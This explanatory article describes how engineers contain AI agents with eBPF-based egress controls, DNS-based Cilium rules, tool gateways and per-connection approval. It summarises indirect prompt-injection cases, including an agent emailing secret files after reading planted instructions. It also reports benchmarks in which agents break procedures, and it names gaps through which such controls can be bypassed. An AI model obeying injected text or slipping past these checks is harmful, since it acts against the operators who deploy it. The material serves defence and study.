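# Containing AI agents with eBPF egress control and policy-enforcing tool gateways

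## Why put fixed limits around an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools, for example to search a database, run a program, send an email or issue a payment. The model chooses each step based on what it has read so far, and nobody can predict its choice with certainty. Companies that run agents therefore put fixed checks outside the model that allow some actions and block others, whatever the model outputs.

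Two such checks can be used together on Linux servers. The first works inside the operating system and controls which outbound network connections are allowed. Engineers can build it with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, pre-checked programs in the kernel (the core of the operating system) when chosen events occur. The second is a tool gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that checks each request against a written policy before passing it on.

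### How an agent acts

On its own, a language model only produces text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (word fragments) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no notion of an action. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the agent's loop, carries out the model's requests and feeds the results back to the model.

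A retailer might have a customer-service agent that is allowed to look up orders, refund less than $500 per call, and run short scripts, for example to add up the items in a large return. A customer writes that a $42 kettle arrived broken. The harness sends the model the message, along with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, in this case to look up order 1173. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result to the model, which may reply with another tool call, this time to refund $42 on the same order. This repeats until the model answers in plain text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own."

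Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared protocol that lets one harness work with tools from many suppliers. Li and colleagues compare the list of tools to the fixed table of operations that an operating system offers to programs.

A second boundary lies lower down, between ordinary programs and the Linux kernel. Ordinary programs, including the harness, run in user space, where they can compute but cannot directly access the disk or network card. The kernel controls the hardware. A program that needs a file or a connection makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call, and the kernel carries it out or refuses it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on the fact that an agent's action can affect the host machine only through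 a system call, whichever model or framework produced it.

A single tool call can start many programs. When the retailer's agent runs a script, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts an interpreter, and the interpreter may start further programs. Each of these is a process, and a process together with everything it starts, directly or indirectly, is a process tree. A check of the tool call alone can miss most of what the tree does. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule about saving code changes. The harness receives a request to run a script, and the forbidden command is inside that script.

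Linux can keep such a tree together in a cgroup, a kernel grouping of processes. A new process starts in its parent's cgroup, so a rule attached to the cgroup applies to the agent and everything it starts. The retailer runs its agent under Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines in containers (isolated sets of processes, each with its own view of files). The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is the pod, which holds one or more containers and has its own cgroup. Egress is traffic that leaves the machine, container or pod where the agent runs.

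### Why a written rule gives no guarantee

The easiest way for the retailer to limit refunds is to write "never refund $500 or more" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every conversation. This usually works, but the instruction reaches the model in the same stream of text as the customer's messages and the contents of the order database, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which parts carry authority.

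Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. In the indirect form that Kashyap and colleagues study, the attacker never talks to the agent and only needs to influence something it will read while working, such as a web page, a document or a search result. The agent then uses its own legitimate privileges on the attacker's behalf.

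Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested a written prohibition against such an attack. They asked an agent running GPT-4.1-mini to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contained planted instructions to send top-secret files to an outside address, and the agent's prompt forbade leaking data. The agent sent the files in all five trials. Five trials of one small, old model give little evidence of how often such attacks succeed. A larger test in the same work used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in tool results. An agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, carried out the attacker's goal in 25.2% of attacked runs. Repeating the user's original request after every batch of tool results reduced this to 14.1%, so reminders helped but still left a substantial risk.

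Agents also break written rules when no one is attacking them. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in fields such as banking and insurance, with the required procedure written into the agent's instructions. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% both reached it and followed the procedure. The 13.8% figure depends on a strict marking scheme, and another language model did part of the marking. On 120 runs that a human expert also marked, the model agreed with the expert 88% of the time.

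In 466 runs of that benchmark, the agent got the right result by the wrong process. Of these, 329 failed only on points of language, such as a missing disclosure or a misleading promise, which the marking model had to judge. The other 137 broke at least one rule that a simple program could test, such as a rule about the order of events or which tools the agent may use. A check on tool calls could in principle have caught violations of these testable rules, but not most of the language failures.

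Agents can fail to follow rules even when they find them. *CXBench* covers many procedures, while *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a single one. After a service outage, the agent had to offer an extension, then one 50% service credit if the customer declined, and only then consider a refund. Three versions of the agent each retrieved this policy in all 30 trials, but they recorded the credit step in only 20, 14 and 20 of them. They were better at avoiding premature refunds, with none in 26 to 30 of the 30 trials, though four failures in 30 is still a poor record for a rule about money.

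Small failure rates add up. If an agent follows a rule in 99% of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of no violation in 100 actions is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. The odds of a clean record drop below even at the 69th action. Raising the rate to 99.9% buys time and little else, since after 1,000 actions the chance is again about 37%.

The evidence suggests that an agent's failures on repeated trials are not independent. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) on 114 retail tasks, four times each, with the store's policy in the prompt. The average success rate in a single trial was 86.3%. If every trial had been an independent draw at that rate, the agents would have succeeded in all four trials on about 55% of tasks (0.863^4). They did so on 71.9%. Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks. Not every failed task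 involves a broken rule, but many attempts did break one. When the researchers switched on an external check, it blocked at least one call in 72 of the 342 pairings of task and model, although the agents still had the full written policy in their prompts.

Clustering makes the 37% figure too pessimistic a forecast for an ordinary day, but it doesn't change the expected number of violations. At a 1% failure rate, 10,000 actions produce about 100 violations on average, whether or not the failures are clustered. Clustering also helps an attacker, who can search for the kind of request on which the model reliably fails.

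In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS considers two ways to control an agent besides giving it instructions. A company can hard-code the sequence of steps, but this removes most of the reason for using an agent along with most of the uncertainty. Or it can have a person approve each important action, but this takes away the agent's autonomy and tires the approvers until they stop reading what they approve. AWS sells a tool gateway, so it has an obvious interest in finding fault with the alternatives, though both objections are fair. It proposes instead to treat the model as untrusted and put the control where the harness turns the model's output into an action.

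### What "deterministic" means here

Vendors and researchers call such controls deterministic. This means only that the check gives the same verdict whenever the request, policy and recorded state are the same.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formally describes how a monitor checks a proposed tool call. When the agent proposes a call *t* in state *s*, the monitor holds the call, computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), and applies the policy to *s′*. If the policy returns "block", the monitor discards *s′*, keeps *s* and sends the agent an explanation. Otherwise, the tool runs and the monitor records *s′* as the new state.

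Suppose the retailer also caps refunds at $1,000 per customer per day, and the record shows that one customer has received $700 today. If the agent requests a $400 refund, the monitor blocks it because the total would reach $1,100, and the record stays at $700. If the agent then requests $200, the monitor allows it and updates the record to $900. If the agent repeats the $200 request, the monitor blocks it because the total would now reach $1,100. Anyone with the request, the policy and the record can work out the monitor's decision by hand.

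It helps to define strictly what counts as part of the request and what counts as system state. AWS writes that policies in Cedar, the authorization language its gateway uses, give the same decision for identical requests regardless of system state. But one of AWS's sample rules uses the current time to block refunds on orders more than 90 days old, so the same refund request can pass on day 89 and fail on day 91. AWS's claim holds only if the current time counts as part of the request.

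Fixed limits let the retailer work out in advance which effects the agent can cause, and so the most that one bad call can cost. They don't make the agent predictable. With the $500 limit in force, the model may still propose a $480 refund for a $42 kettle, or refund the wrong order, and the limit alone will let both through.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a small, separate mechanism that checks every access is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had set up because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the Air Force had mostly kept outsiders away from the machine and cleared everybody inside to the same level. On a shared machine, the danger came from what the panel called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who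 could write and run programs. An agent that can run scripts and may be following a stranger's instructions is in much the same position. It already has an account and credentials, so keeping outsiders away from the machine does not contain it.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism for containing programs while they run (Anderson, 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*). It checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, resources along the top, and permitted operations in the cells. In the retailer's grid, the row for the customer-service agent has "read" under the order database and "refund, below $500" under the payment service.

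Anderson set three requirements for it:

- **It must always be invoked.** If some programs may skip the check, their correctness becomes part of the security of the whole, and somebody has to verify them as well. The usual name for this property is complete mediation.
- **It must be tamper-proof.** A program that can alter the check can grant itself anything.
- **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

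Testing a system by attacking it cannot replace the third requirement. "Tiger teams" had tried to break into standard commercial systems and others supposedly modified for security, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded. Anderson argued that a failed attempt would have proved little, because a team can find flaws but cannot show that none remain. The report applies the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The computer's hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a sort. But the operating system suspended that check whenever it worked on a user's behalf, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to examine.

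Li and colleagues applied the same test to current defences for agents. Rules in a system prompt fail on all three counts because the model may not follow them, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify their effect in advance. Only mechanisms outside the model can pass, and not all of them do. In their experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), several checks applied only to individual tools. A built-in tool for fetching web pages might check the destination, while programs started from the shell skipped that check. Attaching the rule to the process tree solves this because the rule then covers every tool.

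The size requirement is harder to meet on Linux. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. In *ActPlane*, Zheng and colleagues keep their additions to it small, with only the enforcement code in the kernel and the rules that an administrator loads before the agent starts. But it also includes the Linux kernel itself, which has tens of millions of lines of source code, far too many to meet Anderson's standard. In practice, engineers accept the kernel as given and try to keep what they add small enough to check. Anderson also left some matters outside the concept, including authenticating users, protecting communication lines and having hardware that works.

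### The two checks around the retailer's agent

The harness and any scripts it starts run inside the retailer's pod. The model runs on its provider's machines, and the order database and payment service sit behind a tool gateway. The pod therefore needs to reach the model provider and the gateway, but hardly anything else.

The first check is on connections. When a process in the pod tries to open one, an eBPF program attached to the pod's cgroup runs in the kernel and compares the destination with a short list of allowed destinations. The second check is on tool calls. The gateway receives each request to look up an order or make a refund and checks the tool's name and arguments against the policy, including the $500 limit. Both checks deny by default, so they refuse anything the retailer has not expressly allowed.

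Neither check can replace the other. The kernel can detect that a process in the pod is connecting to the gateway, but a rule about destinations cannot read the refund amount, which is inside an encrypted message. The gateway can read the amount, but it can check only the requests that reach it, and a script that connected directly to another service would bypass it. The connection check closes that gap by leaving the pod no other route to the payment service, which is how the gateway meets Anderson's first requirement.

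The arrangement covers only what runs in the pod. Anthropic's guide lists several optional tools, including web search, web fetching and code execution, that run on Anthropic's servers. Connections made there don't pass through the retailer's kernel. A retailer that relies on the connection check has to leave these tools off or control them separately.

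## How does eBPF stop a connection inside the Linux kernel?

The eBPF program that checks connections from the retailer's pod needs perhaps a hundred instructions. Before eBPF, adding checks to the kernel was slow or dangerous. *eBPF Documentation*, the eBPF community's introduction, lists two options. Engineers could convince the Linux developers to change the kernel, then wait several years until ordinary servers ran the new version. Or they could write a kernel module, which runs with the kernel's full powers, so a mistake in it can corrupt the whole system. eBPF lets a running kernel accept small programs from outside after checking them. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts eBPF with the popular approach of bypassing or replacing the kernel.

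### From source code to a running check

An engineer usually writes an eBPF program in a restricted form of C. A compiler turns it into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that don't depend on the type of processor. A loader, an ordinary program with special privileges, passes the bytecode to the kernel through the bpf system call. The eBPF verifier rejects the bytecode unless it can establish that the program is safe to run. If the program passes, the kernel translates it into the processor's own instructions, so it runs about as fast as the rest of the kernel.

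Finally, the loader attaches the program to a hook, a fixed point in the kernel where eBPF programs can run. For the retailer, the hook is at the start of a connection, and the program runs only for processes in the pod's cgroup.

The addresses are stored outside the program in a map, a data store in the kernel that both eBPF programs and ordinary programs can use. When the model provider starts using a new address, the loader adds it to the map without anyone having to compile, verify or load the program again. The new entry takes effect at the next connection attempt. One type of map finds the longest matching prefix of an address, so a single entry such as 203.0.113.0/24 can cover a block of 256 addresses.

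Linux normally lets a process load eBPF programs only if it runs as root or has the CAP_BPF privilege. The retailer's loader therefore runs outside the agent's pod, and the pod must run without these privileges, or the agent could interfere with the check on its connections. The kernel also makes the memory that holds the program read-only. If something tries to modify the program anyway, the kernel crashes rather than run the altered version. This is drastic, but it serves Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof.

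### One connect() call

The retailer's map has three entries:

| Protocol | Address | Port | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 10.20.0.5 | 443 | Tool gateway |
| TCP | 203.0.113.10 | 443 | Model provider |
| UDP | 10.20.0.2 | 53 | The cluster's DNS server, which turns names into addresses |

TCP is the protocol that carries most web traffic. It sets up a connection before it sends data, while UDP sends separate messages without any set-up. In outline, the eBPF program looks like this:

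```
at connect(), for any process in the pod's cgroup:
    key   = (protocol, destination address, destination port)
    entry = look up key in the map
    if there is no entry:
        return 0      (refuse)
    return 1          (allow)
```

Suppose the agent runs a script to add up the items in a large return, and the script tries to send the order data to an outside server at 198.51.100.7. The script's interpreter calls connect() with that address and port 443. The kernel copies the address into its own memory, finds that the process belongs to the pod's cgroup, and runs the attached program. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR*, the program receives the destination address and port, the protocol, and a pointer to the socket (the kernel's record of one end of a connection). The lookup finds no entry, so the program returns 0 and connect() fails with the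 error "operation not permitted". The script then stops or continues without the connection, and the harness can report the error to the model as it would for any other failed step.

If the harness instead connects to 10.20.0.5 on port 443, the lookup finds the gateway's entry and the program returns 1. The kernel then chooses a route and sends the first packet.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, built an egress control for agents on this hook because it runs before the kernel has chosen a route or sent anything. A refused connection produces no packet, so the outside server receives no sign of the attempt. Gopalakrishna's program has 98 instructions, including a rule for UDP and some counters. It changes a connection's destination instead of refusing it, so the connection can be held until an approver has ruled on it.

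The program runs once, at the start of each connection. Deleting a destination from the map therefore blocks new connections to it but doesn't close existing ones. The retailer should attach the program before the agent starts, and restart the pod after deleting a destination.

### Why the rule covers child processes

The check still applied to the interpreter in this example, even though it was not the agent's own process, because it had inherited the harness's cgroup. A program attached to the pod's cgroup covers every container in the pod, because the containers' cgroups sit below the pod's.

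The program's file name makes no difference either. Gopalakrishna ran 36 hostile checks on Linux 6.18 with real cgroups, including connections from child processes and from renamed copies of programs, and the control caught them all. Gopalakrishna wrote both the system and the tests, so the result mostly confirms that the mechanism works as designed.

The same work describes a fallback for machines that can't load eBPF programs. It uses iptables, an older Linux packet filter, and applies the rule to a user account instead of a cgroup. That rule covers the agent only while all its processes run under that account, so the operator must also prevent the agent from switching accounts. The cgroup rule applies whichever account the agent uses, but it depends on the container keeping the agent inside its cgroup.

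### What the eBPF verifier proves

A mistake in kernel code can crash the machine or expose the memory of other programs. The eBPF verifier is meant to rule this out before a program runs, which also makes most safety checks unnecessary while it runs. The verifier simulates the program from the first instruction and tracks what each register (a small storage slot in the processor) could contain at each point.

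Suppose a program reads a byte and uses it to pick a slot in a 16-slot table. A byte can be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program. If the engineer adds a test that the value is below 16, the verifier checks each outcome of the test separately. Where the test succeeds, the value must be between 0 and 15, so the table read is safe.

The retailer's program similarly tests the result of its map lookup. A lookup returns either an entry's location or null, so using the result without checking it could make the program read from an invalid location. Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* explains that the verifier gives the result the type "map value or null". The program may read the value only after testing for null.

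The verifier must also check that the program finishes. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* describes a limit of one million inspected instructions, raised from 128,000 around kernel version 5.2. Since version 5.3, a program may contain loops if the verifier can show that they end, but each pass counts towards the limit. A loop that runs 100 times with 20 instructions per pass uses up at least 2,000. Branches can add more, since 20 separate yes-or-no tests could produce 2^20, or 1,048,576, different paths. The verifier reduces this work by skipping a path when it has already accepted a more general version of the same situation.

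The verifier proves that a program always finishes and that it uses memory only in permitted ways. It doesn't check whether the policy is right. *eBPF Documentation* states, "It is not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing." A program that allows every connection passes verification, as does one that refuses them all.

A more realistic mistake is getting the byte order wrong. The kernel supplies the port number in network byte order, which is the reverse of the order that common server processors use. If the engineer forgets to convert the number before comparing it with 443, the program still compiles and passes the verifier, but on those servers it refuses port 443 and accepts port 47873. The verifier also doesn't check the addresses in the map, so it won't catch a typo there. The retailer needs to test the program with real connections, some that should succeed and some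 that should fail.

The verifier is part of the trusted computing base. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which uses eBPF to record what agents do with files, assumes that the kernel, the verifier and the loader all work correctly. It warns that eBPF's safety mechanisms don't provide an absolute security boundary, and a flaw in the kernel could compromise the whole system.

### Other places to put the check

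An eBPF program can run at many points between a process and the network card. The point determines how early the program acts and what information is available to it.

| Hook | When it acts | What it can read | Does it refuse before any packet leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cgroup connect | When a process calls connect(), before the kernel chooses a route | Destination address and port, protocol, process, cgroup | Yes |
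| cgroup sendmsg | When a process sends a UDP message to an address it names in the call | The same, plus the source address | Yes, for each message |
| BPF-LSM socket hooks | At the kernel's security check within the system call | Socket, destination, process | Yes |
| TC (traffic control) | When a packet enters or leaves through a network interface | Packet headers and contents, but usually not the process | Yes, by dropping the packet |
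| XDP (eXpress Data Path) | When a packet arrives at a network interface | Packet headers and contents | No, since it handles only arriving packets |
| Tracing hook with a kill action | When the kernel reaches a chosen function | The function's arguments, the process | Not reliably, unless the policy also blocks the call |

BPF-LSM is the closest alternative to the connect hook. LSM stands for Linux Security Modules, a set of points where the kernel checks whether a sensitive operation is allowed before performing it. Linux kernel documentation describes BPF-LSM as a way for privileged users to set mandatory access rules for the whole system. These points also cover files and the starting of programs, so one BPF-LSM policy can control those as well as connections. But a system-wide program runs for every process on the machine, so it has to check whether each process belongs to the agent.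 It also has to return a decision immediately, so it can't hold a connection while an outside approver decides. BPF-LSM needs Linux 5.7 or later, released in 2020, which most servers should now have.

Packet-level hooks act later, but they act on every packet, so they can cut off a connection that is already open. XDP handles only arriving packets, but it can still block traffic leaving a pod. A pod usually reaches its machine through a pair of virtual interfaces, and a packet leaving the pod arrives at the machine's end of the pair, where an XDP program can drop it before it reaches the real network. Linux also has a packet hook for cgroups, which covers all packets that a cgroup's processes send.

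Cilium, an open-source networking system for Kubernetes built on eBPF, drops packets that violate its rules on addresses and ports. In an example from Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a pod that may connect only to api.github.com tries to reach support.github.com, and the attempt times out after the five seconds that the test allows. A refusal at the connect hook would have returned an error immediately. An agent that gets no clear error may waste time retrying, so the harness needs a sensible timeout.

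#### Killing the process

Tetragon, a companion project to Cilium, uses eBPF to monitor processes and enforce policies. Its policies attach to kernel functions, among other places. When a process matches a policy, Tetragon can kill the process with a SIGKILL signal, or override the function so that it never runs and the process gets an error.

Killing the process can be the weaker response, because the operation that triggered the kill may still finish. Tetragon's *Enforcement* warns that a process killed while writing to a file may still get its data into the file. Haesbaert, writing for the software company Elastic, explains that Linux acts on a signal just before it returns control to the process, so the kernel may finish the current operation first. An example in Tetragon's *Policy Enforcement* kills a process that connects to a site outside the cluster. The log records the connection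 to port 443 and then the kill, but it doesn't rule out that data left the machine before the process died.

Tetragon's documentation recommends combining the signal with an override when the operation itself must not complete. However, only system calls and security checks generally allow an override. Tetragon's *Hook points* adds that policies attached to other kernel functions depend closely on the kernel version, because those functions can change between versions. Operators should retest such policies after every kernel update.

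### Rules written as domain names

The model provider tells its customers to connect to a name, say api.model.example, and may change the addresses behind it at any time. The process looks up the name before it calls connect(), which receives only an address, so the eBPF program can't read the name from the call.

Cilium closes this gap by reading the answers to DNS lookups. The retailer would write three rules. The first allows TCP connections on port 443 to api.model.example. The second allows the pod to reach the cluster's DNS server and limits which names it can look up. The third allows connections to the tool gateway, which the retailer can identify by its Kubernetes label because it runs in the same cluster. Once any outgoing rule applies to a pod, Cilium blocks any outgoing traffic that no rule allows.

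When the harness wants to send the model a message, the following happens:

1. The harness sends a lookup for api.model.example to the cluster's DNS server.
2. A DNS proxy that Cilium runs on the same machine intercepts the lookup, checks the name against the second rule and forwards it.
3. The server answers with 203.0.113.10. Cilium finds that the first rule covers this name and records the address in a kernel map.
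4. Cilium passes the answer on to the harness. It waits until this point because the harness might otherwise try to connect before the map had the new entry.
5. The harness connects to 203.0.113.10, and the eBPF program finds the address in the map.

The last step takes two lookups. The first turns the address into a number, which Cilium calls an identity, and the second checks whether the pod may reach that identity. *CFP-28427* (Callendrello and Wicki, 2024), a design for version 1.16 of Cilium, reduces the work of handling new addresses. Until then, every address had its own identity, and Cilium had to add each new one to the rules of every pod concerned before it could release the DNS answer. This was a particular problem with Amazon's S3 storage service, which gives out many different addresses in answers that are valid for only five seconds. Under the new design, all the addresses that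 match the same rules share one identity, so Cilium usually needs just one write to a kernel map when a known name gets a new address.

#### Shared addresses

The result is still a rule about addresses. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* states that name-based rules share all the limitations of address-based ones, most importantly that many names can share one address. If the model provider uses a content delivery network, a company that serves many customers' sites from the same machines, then allowing api.model.example may also allow any other site at that address. In a real case described by Callendrello and Wicki, cilium.io and ebpf.io could both resolve to 104.198.14.52 at the time of writing, so a rule that allowed one would have allowed connections to the other.

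The retailer can reduce the problem by asking the provider for an endpoint with its own addresses. Otherwise it needs to check more than the address. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* describes rules on the host name, method and path of web requests, which Cilium applies by sending the traffic through a proxy. But the proxy must be able to read the request, and nearly all traffic to outside services is encrypted.

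Wildcards are imprecise in a different way. In Cilium's example, the pattern \*.github.com covers support.github.com and gist.github.com but not github.com itself, which its author may not expect. The greater risk is that a pattern covers more than its author intended. If a hosting service gives each customer a name under the same domain, a wildcard for that domain allows every customer's name. Exact names are safer for a pod that needs only a few destinations.

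#### Changing records

Each DNS answer comes with a time limit, and Cilium keeps an address in its rules for that long, or longer if a connection is still using it. If a program remembers an address past the limit and tries to connect to it, Cilium may refuse. By default, Cilium also keeps at most 50 addresses per name for each pod, and removes the oldest unused ones when there are more. When these limits cause errors, they mostly block connections that should be allowed, which is inconvenient but safe.

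The rules can also allow connections they should block. An old address can stay in the rules for a while after the provider has given it up, and somebody else may be using it by then. Cilium also shares lookup results between pods. If another pod looks up api.model.example and gets a different address, the retailer's pod is allowed to connect to that address as well. This keeps the rules consistent with the answers that programs receive, but the list of allowed addresses then depends partly on what other pods look up.

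The scheme relies on correct DNS answers, because anyone who can supply a false one can add an address to the rules. Cilium therefore advises operators to intercept lookups only to the cluster's own DNS server. The retailer should also limit the second rule to the names that the pod needs, because a lookup is itself outgoing traffic. Cilium's introductory examples allow a pod to look up any name, which is convenient for a demonstration.

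If Cilium's own software on the machine stops, pods under a DNS rule can't look up names until it restarts. Cilium offers a separate DNS proxy to make this less likely, but still labels it an alpha feature. Microsoft engineers have tried moving the DNS handling into the kernel. Their 2025 talk, *Implementing In-Kernel toFQDN Policies with Cilium & eBPF*, lists encrypted DNS as an open question, since a program can't learn an address from an answer it can't read. The retailer avoids that problem by letting the pod use only the cluster's DNS server, without encryption between the two.

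### IPv6 and UDP

The connect hook is two separate hooks, one for IPv4, the older and shorter form of internet address, and one for IPv6. Linux kernel documentation's *Program Types and ELF Sections* lists them separately, and a program attached to the IPv4 hook doesn't run for IPv6 connections. If an operator attaches an allow-list of IPv4 addresses only to the IPv4 hook, the list doesn't restrict IPv6 connections. To prevent this, the operator can attach a program to both hooks, even if the IPv6 one refuses everything, or turn off IPv6 in the pod.

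UDP can require a second hook. If a process calls connect() on a UDP socket, the connect hook runs, but if it puts the destination in each message instead, only the sendmsg hook runs. The sendmsg hook also has IPv4 and IPv6 versions, and it can make the call fail with the same "operation not permitted" error, according to Borkmann's note accompanying its addition to Linux. Gopalakrishna uses it to restrict UDP messages to the cluster's DNS server. HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, runs over UDP, so blocking other UDP traffic may make some programs fall back to TCP, where the connect hook covers them.

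Those four hooks are for ordinary TCP and UDP traffic. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK* describes a fifth, which runs when a process creates a socket. The retailer can use it to refuse any socket type the agent doesn't need, so that everything outside TCP and UDP also has a rule.

### Doing the same without eBPF

Linux has older ways to restrict connections, and some of them would serve the retailer well.

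**nftables** is the successor to iptables. It filters packets by address, port and protocol, and can match the cgroup that sent them. It can keep allowed addresses in a set that an administrator can update without reloading the rules, much like an eBPF map. For a list of three fixed destinations, it does nearly the same job as eBPF. Gopalakrishna's iptables fallback passed all 33 of the hostile checks that applied to it. The other three tested UDP rules that it doesn't support.

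**Network namespaces** give a group of processes its own network interfaces and routes, and every pod already has one. If the namespace has no connection to the outside, nothing inside it can reach the network. An operator can then add a single link to a proxy that makes all outside connections. This is simple and strong, but the namespace can't filter traffic by destination, so the proxy has to do that.

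**seccomp** filters system calls. It can stop a process from calling connect() at all or from creating certain types of socket, but it can't allow one destination and refuse another. A seccomp filter receives only the call's raw arguments, and connect() takes the destination address as a pointer, which the filter can't follow.

**Landlock** lets a process give up some of its own rights, and those of everything it starts, without administrator privileges. Since Linux 6.7, it can limit TCP connections by port but not by address. Before running a script, a harness could use Landlock to allow TCP connections only to port 443, but the script could still reach most of the web.

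Isovalent (2022), the company behind Cilium and Tetragon, argues that the kernel's built-in controls enforce rules well but are hard to extend, and that the kernel has no support for Kubernetes concepts. Isovalent is promoting its own product, but its point is sound. Something has to translate "this pod may reach that name" into addresses and update them as pods start and stop. An operator with one agent and a few fixed destinations can do that by hand with nftables. For hundreds of pods whose destinations keep changing, a system such as Cilium makes more sense, although the operator then has to trust more software.

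## Can each connection wait for approval from outside the agent?

Each entry in the retailer's eBPF map is a standing permission that lets every process in the pod connect to an address, any number of times, until somebody deletes the entry. Suppose the retailer adds a courier's website so that the agent's scripts can check whether a returned parcel has arrived. The same entry lets any other script in the pod connect to the courier a thousand times a minute, for any purpose.

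Asking a person to approve each new destination provides limited control, because the approval usually covers later connections too. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that asks the user before a command reaches a new host. According to Anthropic's documentation, answering "yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and another option also allows it in future sessions. In one automatic mode, approval lasts only for a single command, but that command can still open many connections to the host.

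OpenSnitch, a firewall for Linux, comes closer to a decision on every connection. Launchpad's *Binary package “opensnitch” in ubuntu noble* lists rules that apply once, until the application restarts, or forever. An older version defaulted to "allow" if nobody answered its prompt within 15 seconds. That is a poor default for an agent that runs unattended, though it may suit a desktop user who has stepped away.

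Gopalakrishna's *Connection Escrow* (October 2026) holds each TCP connection until an approver, a separate service that the agent can't reach, makes a new decision about it.

### How the connection waits

Gopalakrishna's eBPF program can't wait for the answer itself, so it redirects the connection to an interceptor, an ordinary program on the same machine but outside the pod. When a script in the retailer's pod tries to reach the courier at 192.0.2.30 on port 443, the following happens:

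1. The eBPF program at the connect hook reads the socket's cookie, a number that identifies the socket. Under that number, it records the original destination, the process, the cgroup and the time. It then replaces the destination with the interceptor's address.
2. The script's connect() call succeeds, with no sign that the destination has changed. Nothing has gone to the courier.
3. The interceptor looks up the cookie and retrieves the record. It adds the program's file, a hash (a short fingerprint) of that file, and the identity of the pod.
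4. The interceptor reads the first bytes that the script sends, up to 4 KiB, for at most 150 milliseconds. In an unencrypted web request these contain the method, host and path. In an encrypted connection they usually contain the server's name.
5. The interceptor sends all this to the approver, which applies its policy and returns a signed verdict.
6. If the verdict is "allow", the interceptor opens its own connection to 192.0.2.30, forwards the stored bytes and relays the traffic in both directions. Otherwise it resets the script's connection.

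The cookie identifies the connection in each of these steps. eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_get_socket_cookie* describes it as an 8-byte number, generated by the kernel, that stays the same for the life of the socket and that programs can assume to be unique. Because the agent can't choose the cookie, it can't pass off one connection as another. A companion eBPF program records the cookie for each local address and port, so the interceptor can find the cookie of a connection from a pod with its own network namespace.

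The agent can't ask for its own approval either. A connection to the approver goes through the same redirect, and the policy always refuses it. The approver also accepts only records that the interceptor has authenticated with a key the pod doesn't have.

Kashyap and colleagues' system holds operations without redirecting them. It stops the calling process, aborts its system call, and has the kernel restart the call after a separate service has decided whether to allow it.

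#### Identifying the program

The hash comes from the file that the kernel is running, so renaming or copying a program doesn't change the hash. For a script, that file is the interpreter. If the harness and the scripts use the same copy of Python, they have the same hash, so the approver can't use it to tell them apart. The retailer could solve this by running the scripts in a separate pod with its own identity.

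The rules that come with the prototype depend on the pod's identity and match the destination, the port and, where the interceptor can read them, the method and path of the request. They can also cap the number of connections over time. They don't use the hash, so an operator who wants to let only one program reach the courier has to supply a policy engine that checks for that program.

### One verdict for one socket

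There is always some delay between checking an action and carrying it out, and the situation can change in the meantime. Engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that checks a file or a web page, then acts on its outdated copy after the original has changed. The survey lists only two papers on the problem.

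One of them, *Mind the Gap* (2025), proposes combining the tool that checks and the tool that acts into a single tool, which removes the delay between the two calls. An approval from a separate service can't work that way, because the request and the answer take time. Gopalakrishna accepts the delay and makes each approval specific to one connection. In outline, the approver signs this:

verdict = Sign(request ID, socket cookie, H(destination, first bytes), allow or deny, time issued, expiry time, nonce)

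H is a hash that changes if the destination or the first bytes change, and the nonce is a number that the approver uses only once. The interceptor releases a connection only if the signature is the approver's, the ID, cookie and hash match, and the verdict is an unexpired, unused "allow".

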